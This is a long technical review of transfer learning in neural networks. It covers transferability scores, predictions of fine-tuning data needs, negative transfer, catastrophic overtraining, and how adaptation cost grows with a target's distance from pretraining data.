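The fixed ranking doesn't use the target, yet no score beat it on any dataset. Its performance may be somewhat inflated, because the team may have known the results when choosing the order, which doesn't always follow size. For example, it puts GoogleNet above the larger Inception-v3. But no single order could do this well unless the correct ranking were nearly the same for every target. Someone who knew only that larger networks usually do better would have done well on this benchmark.

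Singh and colleagues then removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, leaving one model per family. Every score fell below 0.6 on every dataset except the textures and the pet breeds. Finally, they checked whether a large gap between two models' scores meant a large gap in accuracy, and for nearly all the scores this relation was weak. On pet breeds, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5% or of 0.5%. Such a gap would therefore be little help in deciding whether to use a better-scoring but slower model.

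The problem also occurs outside image classification. In LogME's tests on language tasks, RoBERTa performed best every time. In a benchmark of object detectors, one model performed best on four of the five tasks.

### What can be said for the scores

These results are clearer evidence against the benchmark than against the scores. If the remaining models have nearly the same accuracy, their true order depends partly on chance in fine-tuning, which no score can predict. Singh and colleagues note that some accuracy gaps in such benchmarks are as small as 0.2%. A score with a weighted tau below 0.6 among seven similar models may therefore still be informative, but it does not reliably pick the best model.

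Ibrahim and colleagues had defended the H-score by arguing that it did badly in earlier tests because it was poorly estimated, not because the idea was poor. That defence may apply here too, since Singh and colleagues cite the 2019 version, which had a weighted tau of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 but 0.04 on textures. The repaired version needed a second correction before it could compare models with different numbers of features. Projecting every model's features to 128 dimensions raised the score's correlation with accuracy from 0.02 to 0.86 across nine models.

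Earlier in 2025, the critics had proposed a benchmark and two scores. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) used six newer types of network and seven datasets, including bacteria, satellite images and plant diseases. The first score adds up the average distance between the examples of each pair of classes. The second measures how much the share of neighbours with a different label varies from example to example. The paper reported gains of up to 32% in Kendall's tau over existing scores. However, as defined, the first score doubles if every feature doubles, even though this doesn't make the classes easier to separate.

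In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) pretrained the 11 standard networks on other datasets as well as ImageNet. ETran's average weighted tau was 0.562 with ImageNet as the source and 0.143 with CIFAR-100. A score that works for models pretrained on a broad source may therefore fail for models pretrained on a narrow one.

The same team proposed a score that needs no target labels. The model labels the target inputs and trains on those labels for two epochs, and the score is higher the less its weights change. This score did better than the others when the source was CIFAR-100 or Caltech101, a set of object photographs, but ETran did better when the source was ImageNet. The method requires a little training, and it gives the same score to every target task with the same inputs, so it can't distinguish predicting readmission from predicting refused claims.

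Scoring also takes a lot of compute when there are many candidate models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than 15,000 image classifiers. *ModelLens* (2026) points out that running the target data through tens of thousands of models is infeasible, and that even selectors that learn from past transfers, such as Model-Spider, need this step.

### Comparing targets instead of models

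To test whether a pretrained model is harder to adapt to more distant tasks, we need to hold the model fixed and compare targets. A score that ranks models perfectly for each target may not help with this, for the same reason that *Taskonomy*'s affinities can't show which target is harder.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well LEEP predicts accuracy across 200 target tasks, each made by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from CIFAR-100. They adapted an ImageNet model and a CIFAR-10 model to each task, and LEEP's correlation with accuracy was above 0.94 in every case. But LEEP and accuracy both tend to be lower when there are more classes, because there are more ways to be wrong, so much of the correlation could come from the number of classes alone.

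To correct for this, Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy relative to guessing:

relative accuracy = (accuracy − 1/C) / (1/C)

When accuracy was replaced by relative accuracy, defined as C × accuracy − 1 where C is the number of classes, the correlation was −0.95 for LEEP and for negative conditional entropy, at least 0.97 for the repaired H-score, and 0.96 for LogME. But relative accuracy overcorrects for the number of classes. A model with 60% accuracy on 100 classes gets 59, while one with 95% accuracy on two classes gets 0.9. The H-score also tends to grow with the number of classes, since its maximum is C − 1. Both sets of correlations therefore mostly reflect the number of classes.

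Targets with the same number of classes give a fairer test. On the 50 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with only the readout retrained, the correlations with accuracy for VGG19 (an older network) and ResNet-50 were, respectively, 0.65 and 0.68 for LEEP, 0.81 and 0.87 for the repaired H-score, and 0.85 and 0.83 for LogME. The scores therefore help predict which targets are easier, at least among sets of small everyday photographs, which are all fairly close to ImageNet.

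LEEP also gave some information about how many epochs of training a transfer needs, although only for averages over many tasks. Nguyen and colleagues sorted small target tasks into five levels by LEEP, fine-tuned an ImageNet model on each task, and recorded when its accuracy reached the final accuracy of a baseline trained from scratch. On average, models on tasks at higher levels reached that accuracy in fewer epochs and finished further above it.

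### Predicting how many examples a task needs

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to directly predict how many labelled examples a task needs. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples per task. Some tasks improved quickly, with only 50 examples, while others barely improved until they had many more. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which tasks would improve quickly.

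For each task, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is human performance, or the model's best score if that was higher. They plotted the rescaled accuracy against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale and took the area under the curve. An area near 1 means a few examples are enough.

To predict the area, they look at how training on different examples would change the model. The gradient for an example is the list of weight changes that would reduce the loss on it fastest. If the gradients of many examples point the same way, learning from one example also helps with the others, so the task should need fewer of them. The method has four steps:

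1. Run up to 2,500 unlabelled examples through the model and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these and calculate the gradient for each.
3. Take the median cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.
4. Convert this number into an area with a straight line fitted to the other 29 tasks.

The average error was 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1. Je and Raffel compare this with an error of 0.391 for assuming that nothing improves before 5,000 examples, but that baseline is easy to beat. Predictions based on gradient size or the model's confidence had errors of about 0.13, and neither was statistically significant. Guessing the average area for every task would probably do about as well as those two, so the real gain is a drop in error from roughly 0.13 to 0.086.

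An error of 0.086 in the area still leaves a wide range for the number of examples needed. At the average gradient similarity of 0.21, the fitted line gives an area of 0.42. Je and Raffel turn areas into curves with a power function. If the logarithmic scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, this curve reaches 80% of the possible improvement at about 1,400 examples. With an area 0.086 higher or lower, it would reach 80% at about 850 or 2,000 examples.

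Even so, such a prediction can save work. Three strategies were compared for reaching 90% of the possible improvement. Labeling 5,000 examples at the outset wasted 2,602 of them on average. Adding examples in stages wasted none but took five extra training runs. Following the prediction wasted 701 labels and took one extra run.

The fitted line also worked for ten tasks of other kinds, including text generation, with an error of 0.109. But the line differed between models, with a slope of 0.545 for Llama and 0.797 for Mistral 7B, so each new model needs its own set of fully measured tasks.

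Je and Raffel had no from-scratch baseline, so their measure can't separate a task that is hard in itself from one that is far from the pretraining data. It also assumes that the model can get close to its ceiling with 5,000 examples. This assumption failed on two broad exam benchmarks, MMLU and MedMCQA, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples, and the errors in the predicted number of examples grew.

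## Negative transfer: when a pretrained start is worse than none

A transferability score can pick the best of several pretrained models for a target, but even the best may do worse than a network that starts from random weights. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with the first experimental evidence of this effect. They concluded in 2005 that transfer "may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar". That conclusion left open how dissimilar tasks must be for transfer to hurt, and what baseline to compare it with.

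### The definition

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed an exact definition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data, T the target data and R the error on new target examples. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the same algorithm runs without the source. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. If the error is 30% with the source and 25% without it, the gap is 5 points.

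Comparing the same algorithm with and without source data avoids two problems. If we compared the best algorithm that may use the source with the best one that may not, negative transfer could never occur, because the first algorithm can ignore the source. If we compared a particular algorithm with the best possible algorithm that uses only target data, a mediocre algorithm that ignores the source would count as negative transfer. We also couldn't measure the gap, since nobody knows the best possible algorithm.

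When a pretrained model is fine-tuned, the source affects training only through the starting weights, so A(∅, T) is the from-scratch baseline, trained on the same target data with the same budget. What "the same algorithm" should mean for settings such as the learning rate is less clear. A rate that suits fine-tuning may be too low for random weights, which makes the baseline look worse than it is and can hide negative transfer. Tuning the settings separately for each start makes the comparison fairer.

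The term also has other meanings. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, point out that in multi-task learning it refers to interference between tasks that a network learns together. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, it can also refer to the loss of earlier skills. Each effect requires a different comparison:

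| Effect | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Negative transfer | Target performance is worse from the pretrained start than from random weights |
| Small positive transfer | Target performance is slightly better from the pretrained start than from random weights |
| Forgetting | Source performance is worse after adaptation than before |
| Interference in joint training | One network trained on both tasks does worse than separate networks |
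| Loss of plasticity | The longer a network has already trained, the worse it learns a new task |

A pretrained network can forget its source task completely and still do better on the target than a network trained from scratch. Loss of plasticity, which researchers have studied mainly in small networks and in reinforcement learning, counts as negative transfer only when the network learns the target worse than a new network would.

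### The amount of target data can change the verdict

Wang and colleagues tested the definition on photographs of 31 kinds of office object. The source was product pictures from amazon.com, and the target was photographs taken with a digital SLR camera. They damaged the source by distorting a share of the images and assigning random labels to an equal share, drawn independently. The algorithm, DANN, learns to classify both sets while making their features hard to tell apart. The table gives the negative transfer gap in percentage points of accuracy, where a positive number means that using the source lowered accuracy on the target.

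| Share of target training images with labels | No damage | 30% damaged | 70% damaged | 90% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

With no target labels, the baseline is about 3% accurate, no better than guessing, so even a badly damaged source helps. With labels for half of the images, the baseline reaches about 89%, and even the undamaged source does harm. Whether a source does harm therefore depends on the amount of target data as well as on the two tasks.

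The type of damage also mattered. Another pair used a source of webcam photographs, which resemble the SLR ones. With 30% of the target labels, damaging 70% of the images and 70% of the labels produced a negative transfer gap of 1.8 points. Distorting every image but keeping the correct labels still left a benefit of 6.5 points. In this pair, wrong labels did more harm than distorted images, so task distance mattered more than input distance.

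The gap also depended on the algorithm. With 70% damage and at most three labelled target images per class, the six neural methods had average gaps ranging from −2.7 to 4.4 points on the same data. However, in all but one of the transfers, the networks started from ImageNet weights both with and without the source photographs, so the gaps measure the effect of adding those photographs, not the effect of a pretrained start.

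### Equal tokens or equal compute

The definition requires an equal budget for both starts, but a budget can be equal in more than one sense, and its size affects the comparison. In 2018, He, Girshick and Dollár found that object detectors trained from random weights caught up with detectors pretrained on ImageNet if they trained for longer. Pretraining gave a large advantage on a short schedule but mainly saved time on a long one.

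Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, trained 12 language models, with 108 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on bug reports, forum posts and other text about software. One copy of each model started from its published weights and another from random weights. They ran this training with two budgets. With equal tokens, every model trained on 3.3 billion tokens. With equal compute, every model used about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so small models trained on more text than large ones. Peña and Herbold then fine-tuned both copies on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a report describes a bug. The table shows average scores for three of the models.

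| Model | Published weights | Continued, equal tokens | From scratch, equal tokens | Continued, equal compute | From scratch, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 71.1% | 72.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 xl | 75.5% | 74.6% | 70.8% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| ModernBERT large | 72.4% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 72.0% |

RoBERTa base has 125 million parameters, so the equal-compute budget covered 11.7 billion training tokens, and the version trained from scratch almost caught up with the pretrained one. GPT-2 xl has 1.6 billion parameters, so that budget covered only 0.68 billion tokens, and the from-scratch version fell much further behind.

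Comparing a model trained from scratch with the published weights can wrongly suggest negative transfer. RoBERTa base trained from scratch scored 0.5 points below the published model with equal tokens and 2.2 points above it with equal compute, although neither difference met the researchers' threshold for a decisive result. The published model had not been trained on the software text, and the copy that had was still slightly ahead of the model trained from scratch.

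ModernBERT large was the only model that did better on both budgets when trained from scratch than with continued pretraining, by 2.6 points each time. This meets the definition of negative transfer, but Peña and Herbold ran each experiment with a single random seed and can't rule out chance or poor settings. The published weights also beat both versions, so the extra training caused the harm.

Other results probably understate what training from scratch can do. BERT large and RoBERTa large scored only about 21% from random weights, compared with 63% and 57% for the published models. The runs from random weights probably failed. Every pretraining run used the same peak learning rate, which was a compromise and may have been too low for random weights. Neither budget counts the compute spent on the published weights. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who can download the weights for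 free, but not for someone who wants to know the total compute needed to produce an ability.

Developers sometimes decide against a pretrained start without testing it. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from random weights to predict the efficiency of Google's computing clusters from text descriptions. They argued that pretraining on ordinary language might not help, because the task depends more on correlations between structured tokens than on what words mean. The model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.9 with the true values. This shows that the task doesn't need language pretraining, but not whether pretraining would have hurt.

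### A worked example with two weights

The simplest model of negative transfer is a linear regression that pulls its weights towards those of a source task. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, analyse a general version with several sources. With one source, the learner picks the weights b that minimise

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b − s‖²

Here X holds the inputs of n target examples, y holds their answers, s is the list of source weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. Without a source, s is replaced by zero, which gives ordinary ridge regression. Suppose that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated, and that this also holds exactly in the sample. If w is the list of true target weights and σ² the variance of the noise in the answers, the expected squared error of two learned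 weights is

(λ / (n + λ))² · ‖s − w‖² + 2σ²n / (n + λ)²

The second term is the same with and without the source. The source therefore helps if it is closer to w than zero is, and harms if it is further away. Suppose the target weights are (1, 0), which have a squared distance of 1 from zero. The source (0.8, 0.6) has a squared distance of 0.4 from the target, so it helps. The source (−0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 2.5, so it harms. With λ = 10 and σ² = 1, the errors are:

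| Target examples | No source | Source (0.8, 0.6) | Source (−0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 0.0248 | 0.0198 | 0.0372 |
| 1,000 | 0.00206 | 0.00200 | 0.00221 |

Both effects fade as the target data grow, because the source's pull is fixed and more data outweigh it. With 10 examples, the bad source more than doubles the error, while with 1,000 it adds about 7%.

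The harm from a bad source fades with more target data when λ is fixed. Boharon and Dar instead multiply the penalty by n, so it grows in proportion to the data and the extra error from a bad source never disappears. DANN's loss also keeps the source's weight constant however many target labels there are, because it adds the average error on the source to the average error on the labelled target examples. This helps explain why more target labels mostly increased the harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

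The example also shows that a harmful source can be highly informative. The source (−1, 0) is the target with its sign reversed, like the readmission sorter that has to give wrong labels. Its squared distance from the target is 4, and with 10 examples it raises the error from 0.30 to 1.05. No other source of the same length does more harm, yet changing its sign would give the exact answer. The general form of Boharon and Dar's penalty can correct for this by transforming the weights before comparing them with the source. A learner that used the right transformation would need no target data.

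A source can also point in the right direction and still do harm because its weights are too large. The source (2.5, 0) has a squared distance of 2.25 from the target, so zero is a better start.

### Weak shared signal

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) also attribute harm to large weights in their theory, presented in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*. In their setting, half of each input carries a signal and the other half is noise. Both tasks share part of the signal, and the rest is specific to each task. They train a two-layer network on the source task, copy a fraction of its filters into a new network, fill the rest with random weights and train the new network on the target task.

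Yuan and colleagues prove that the target error is close to the best possible if the number of input dimensions is below a constant times a certain ratio. Source examples increase the ratio's numerator in proportion to the fourth power of the shared signal's length, but they increase its denominator even if there is no shared signal. So if the shared signal is very weak, more source data makes the condition harder to meet, as does a less noisy source.

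A long or clean training run on the source gives the copied filters large weights. When the filters share little with the target, these weights amplify the noise in the target examples, and the new network memorises it. This fits Yu and Guth's experiments, in which weight growth during pretraining on random labels was one reason the network memorised new random labels faster. The proof covers only a small network and artificial data, but it gives a precise case in which improving the source model makes transfer worse.

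### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer and colleagues found a related effect in OLMo-1B and named it catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion version, and did about 2% worse on a set of science questions. On a range of tests, it only matched the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

They attribute it to progressive sensitivity, their term for the way the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. To measure this sensitivity, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise to the weights. With more pretraining, the noisy models' error in predicting web text first fell and then rose, because pretraining at first improved the models faster than their sensitivity grew, but later the sensitivity grew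 faster.

Their mathematical example is a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its source task one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength f lowers the loss by f². But once noise disturbs the weights, having learned the feature also raises the loss by about c · f, where c grows with the size of the noise and the number of dimensions. Suppose the strengths are 5, 3 and 1, and c is 2. Learning the second feature lowers the loss by 9 and the noise adds back 6, so the network still benefits. Learning the third lowers the loss by 1 but the noise adds back 2, so the network ends up with a higher loss after the noise than if it had not learned that feature.

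When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models instead of adding noise, the damage was mostly forgetting. They used the learning rate that worked best on each of six target tasks. With very long pretraining, the error on web text rose for four of the tasks, but the error on the target itself rose for only two. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but sometimes gave worse results on the target.

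The comparison is between two pretrained models and does not include a model trained from scratch. A one-billion-parameter model trained only on instruction data would presumably do far worse than either, so catastrophic overtraining is not negative transfer as defined. It is closer to loss of plasticity combined with forgetting. The definition could still apply to the extra 0.7 trillion tokens alone, since adding them to the source data made the final result worse.

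It is also unclear how common the effect is. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo did not show it with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would with more. At 3 trillion, the larger model had been trained on about a seventh as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B. If tokens per parameter determine the turning point, which nobody has shown, the larger model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens.

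*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that when different checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo are fine-tuned on school mathematics, longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, meaning that small disturbances lead to different solutions. In small vision models, longer pretraining had the opposite effect. Stability is not the same as accuracy, so these results support the claim about sensitivity more than the claim about final performance.

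*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. This fits the OLMo checkpoints, since the later ones had trained at lower rates. It is less clear how this would explain the small models, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all of them, however long they trained.

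*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares three ways to fine-tune OLMo-1B checkpoints: ordinary fine-tuning, gradually replacing the pretraining loss with the instruction loss, and mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The last two methods performed well on the instruction task, and long pretraining hurt them less than it hurt ordinary fine-tuning. The damage from adapting the same checkpoint to the same target can therefore depend on the path that training takes.

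### Remedies

Wang and colleagues reduced the harm in their experiments by giving less weight to source examples that don't resemble the target. They trained a discriminator to tell source examples from target examples using both the image and the label. If it gives an example a probability D of coming from the target, the example gets a weight of D / (1 − D), so a source picture with a wrong label counts for little. With half of the target images labelled and 90% damage to the source, this raised accuracy from 65.4% to 89.8%, slightly above the baseline without a source. With only 10% of the target images labelled, it reduced the gap to the baseline from 18.4 points to 1.6. The method needs the source data, which people who download a pretrained model usually don't have.

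Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, need only the model. They freeze the pretrained network, train a small new network on the raw inputs alongside it, and put a readout on the features of both. If the pretrained features are useless, the new network can learn the target by itself. If they are useful, it only has to learn what they leave out. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error above the best possible is at most

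r^(2d/(2k+d)) · n^(−2k/(2k+d)) + p/n

Here n is the number of target examples, d the number of input dimensions, k the smoothness of the target function and p the number of pretrained features, while r measures how much is left to learn after the best linear readout of those features. With d = 6 and k = 1.5, the first term falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples, whereas halving p/n takes only twice as many. Good pretrained features make r small, which leaves mainly the faster-falling p/n term.

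Even for useless features, the error falls at about the same rate as when training from scratch. The title goes further, since a method can match the rate and still have twice the error at every sample size, which would be negative transfer by the definition. The bound is also uninformative for small target datasets because of its p/n term, which is above 8 with 2,048 features and 250 images, while the true answers lie between −1 and 1. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. Xu and colleagues do report that the method consistently protected performance on image, text and tabular data.

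Selective forgetting removes some of what a pretrained model knows. Jiang, Chan and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer questions from other subjects and treated the answers as samples of its knowledge. For each answer, they calculated how far the weights would be from those that suit the target after one training step on that answer, with differences in sensitive weights counting more. They then trained the model to unlearn the answers that conflicted most, one for every seven target examples.

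Forgetting some pretrained knowledge raised average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 39.12% with ordinary fine-tuning to 40.91%, and accuracy on psychology questions from 46.42% to 50.10%. But forgetting elementary science reduced accuracy on dentistry questions by 4.53% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and forgetting psychology reduced it by 4.10%. Three other methods, adapted from related problems, had lower averages than ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments suggest that some pretrained knowledge interferes with learning a target task, but they had no from-scratch baseline, so they don't show that the model would have been better off without pretraining.

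### How much of the harm comes from the method

These remedies work, to different degrees, without changing the source or the target, so the distance between the tasks can't be the only cause of the harm. The definition leads to the same conclusion, since the best algorithm can ignore the source and so is never harmed by it. Distance limits how much a source can help, but a source does harm only if the learner keeps relying on it.

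In the two-weight example, most of the extra error from the bad source was due to the method, because a pull of λ = 10 was too strong for 10 target examples. If we choose the best λ separately for each case, the error falls from 0.300 to 0.167 without a source and from 0.675 to 0.185 with the source (−0.5, 0.5). The extra error from the bad source falls from 0.375 to about 0.02.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the best λ from target examples. With few examples, it can't reliably distinguish a harmful source from a helpful one, as the remaining gap in Wang and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests. Always ignoring the source avoids any harm but also gives up the benefit, which is largest when target data are scarce. Using a source before there is enough evidence to judge it therefore carries some risk of negative transfer.

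The method can also make a distant target seem harder to reach than it is, as Kotha and Liang's results for code suggested. Tuning the method for each target, and for the from-scratch baseline, removes some of this bias.

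## How adaptation cost changes with distance from pretraining

Even with a well-tuned method, the cost of adapting a pretrained model varies across targets. How this cost grows with a target's distance from the pretraining data is a separate question that is harder to test than it seems.

### Four candidate shapes

Suppose we measure distance on a scale from 0 to 4, and that adapting a model to the nearest target takes 100 labelled examples. The cost could then follow any of these patterns:

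| Distance | Flat | Gradual | Steep | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

In the gradual pattern, each unit of distance adds the same number of examples. In the steep pattern, each unit multiplies the number by the same factor, here 3. In the threshold pattern, the number of examples stays low up to a certain distance and then jumps.

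The 10,000 in the last column is the cost of training from scratch. Anyone who has the resources to do that can discard the pretrained weights, so adaptation need never cost much more. The steep curve would therefore level off soon after distance 4, since the next step would otherwise take it to 24,300.

Whether a curve counts as gradual or steep depends on the scale used for distance. If we relabel the distances 0 to 4 as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, the steep column becomes a straight line, with 100 examples per unit. The new labels are as valid as the old ones unless the distance has a natural unit, such as bits. Under any relabelling, a flat curve stays flat, and the ratio between the most and the fewest examples needed for a target stays the same (81 in the steep column, 5 in the gradual one). That ratio is therefore safer to compare across studies than the shape of the curve.

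### What a fair test needs

Distance has to be measured independently of the transfer results. *Taskonomy*'s affinities, for example, record how well each transfer went, so a plot of cost against affinity would rise by construction. Inferring distance from a fitted exponent has the same problem, and it led to opposite interpretations of a small exponent in Hernandez and colleagues' work and the electrocardiogram study.

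The test also has to distinguish a target task's difficulty from its distance from pretraining. Suppose a language model needs 1,000 examples to learn to sort film reviews and 20,000 to learn to sort legal clauses. If training from scratch takes 50,000 and 1,000,000 examples, pretraining has reduced the number needed by a factor of 50 in both cases. Sorting legal clauses is harder to learn, but these numbers are not evidence that it is further from pretraining.

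One way to remove this confound is to keep the source fixed and divide each cost by the baseline for that target. Another is to keep the target fixed and vary the source, although a source can do badly because it is a poor starting point for every target. Testing each of several sources on each of several targets addresses both problems.

Finally, the test needs several distances, because two points are compatible with every rising curve in the table. Finding a threshold requires closely spaced points on both sides of it. Most studies also fix the budget and record the error instead of the adaptation cost, and the same difference in error can correspond to very different amounts of data.

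### Image networks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, compared transfer between similar and dissimilar halves of ImageNet. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied its first few layers into a new network, randomly initialized the rest, and trained the new network on the other half. For the similar pair, they split the 1,000 classes at random, so each half got about six or seven of the 13 cat-family classes. For the dissimilar pair, they put the 551 classes of man-made things in one half and the 449 classes of natural things in the other. They also trained a baseline network from scratch on each half.

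With the copied layers frozen, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly between the random halves. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. As a control, the team copied layers into a new network for the same half. Accuracy still fell when they froze the middle layers, because the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. This effect explained most of the loss at layers three to five, and the specialisation of the features explained most of it at layers six and seven. Some of the accuracy lost in adapting a network therefore does not depend on the distance between tasks.

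Features transferred worse between man-made and natural things than between random halves, which shows that distance matters. But with only two distances, the experiment can't show whether transfer worsens gradually or steeply with distance. The comparison also kept the copied layers frozen. Fine-tuning them on the random halves produced networks that beat the baseline by 1.6% on average, even though each half had about 645,000 images.

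The target's difficulty also affected these results. Networks trained on the natural half did better than those trained on the man-made half. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the natural half was easier because it had fewer classes, because its classes were easier to tell apart, or both.

Other studies covered more targets but ordered them more loosely. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) sorts 15 recognition tasks into categories by their similarity to ImageNet classification, and reports that the usefulness of a given layer's features varied with the distance to the target. In 2019, Zhai and colleagues published the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 tasks in three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and structured tasks such as counting the objects in a scene. Each task allows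 1,000 labelled examples. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the largest advantage over training from scratch on the natural photographs. Because the groups' distances from ImageNet can be ranked only by intuition, the results support a decline in the benefit of pretraining with distance but do not establish the shape of that decline.

Mensink and colleagues (2021) compared transfers across kinds of image, such as consumer photographs, driving scenes and aerial views. The most important factor was whether the source included the kind of image found in the target. Using a source much broader than the target did little harm, so distance in their results is asymmetric.

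### Rare concepts and unfamiliar facts

How often something appears in the pretraining data is another possible measure of distance, and it doesn't depend on the results of adaptation. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often everyday concepts appear in the pretraining data of models that match images with text. Without any fine-tuning, a model's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the concept's frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times more data than the last. They described this as an exponential need for data.

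This is the best-known evidence for a steep curve, but it concerns performance before adaptation. A model that has rarely seen a certain bird may still learn to recognise it from a few labelled photographs if its features already capture plumage and beaks. How steep the curve looks also depends on the scale used, because accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of frequency, which means that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more images.

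Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions and varied the share of questions whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the known answers faster than the unknown ones, and as it learned the unknown answers, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely. All the questions had the same form, so the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned the answers in pretraining.

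Some of this extra training is unavoidable. A person's place of birth can't be worked out from general knowledge, so any learner has to store it. If the model already stored the fact during pretraining, fine-tuning only has to teach it to give the answer in the right form. A network trained from scratch would have to store both kinds of fact. The slower learning therefore shows that pretraining helps little with new facts, but it is no evidence that pretraining makes them harder to learn than they would be from scratch.

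In 2025, Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents asserting false claims that conflicted with what the models had learned. The models often took up the claims in a way that resembled real knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world took hold less firmly. This fits the idea that less plausible claims require more training. Finding out how fast that requirement grows would mean measuring how many more documents an implausible claim needs to take hold as firmly as a plausible one.

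### Crossing sources with targets

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, separated distance from difficulty by generating their own text. They trained small models on collections of real text, including TinyStories, a set of simple computer-written children's stories, and used these models as generators. Each generator predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, using internal vectors of d numbers. A small n yields text that makes sense only over a few words, while a small d makes the predictions cruder at every range. Varying n from 3 to 32 and d from 64 to 1,024 gave nine generators.

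The team pretrained two-layer and four-layer transformers on text from each of nine generators, then fine-tuned each model on each generator's text, giving 81 source-target pairs. Each fine-tuning run on the story generators used about 106 million tokens, and the team set the learning rate separately for each pair.

For generated text, the lowest possible loss is known. It is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the generator's exact probabilities. Das and colleagues therefore scored each pair by

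gap = final loss ÷ entropy rate of the target − 1

If a target has an entropy rate of 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the fine-tuned model reaches a loss of 2.0 nats, the gap is 11% of the entropy rate.

Most of the variation in the gap came from the target. Targets with a lower entropy rate, which contain more for a model to learn, had larger gaps. At the same entropy rate, the gap was larger for targets with a longer range, where tokens further apart still carried information about each other. For example, the generators with n = 4 and d = 1,024 and with n = 32 and d = 64 both have an entropy of 2.537 nats per token, but the second can use a much longer context, and generators like it were harder to match.

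The source mattered mainly when it carried less information than the target. The team fitted this formula:

gap ≈ a + b × (target's entropy rate) + c × log(target's range) + penalty

The penalty applies only if the source's entropy rate is higher than the target's. The formula explained 82–99% of the variation among the 81 pairs, depending on the model and the text, and predicted the gaps about as well for targets left out of the fit.

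The gap differs between targets even when the source and the target are the same generator, at a distance of zero. If only the simplest generator were used as the source, a plot of the gap against the difference in entropy would therefore rise partly because of target difficulty. In these experiments, this confound was larger than the effect being studied.

Some of the effect of entropy comes from defining the gap as a percentage of the minimum loss. A loss 0.2 nats above the minimum is a gap of 11% for the richest story generator, which has an entropy rate of 1.756, and 7% for the simplest, which has an entropy rate of 2.843. Measuring the gap in nats would have shown how much of the effect remains.

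Moving from rich text to simpler text required almost no extra adaptation, while moving from simple text to richer text required gradually more the simpler the source was. Mensink and colleagues found the same asymmetry in images. It also agrees with the distance defined by Achille, Paolini and colleagues, under which a task is close to a source that contains it.

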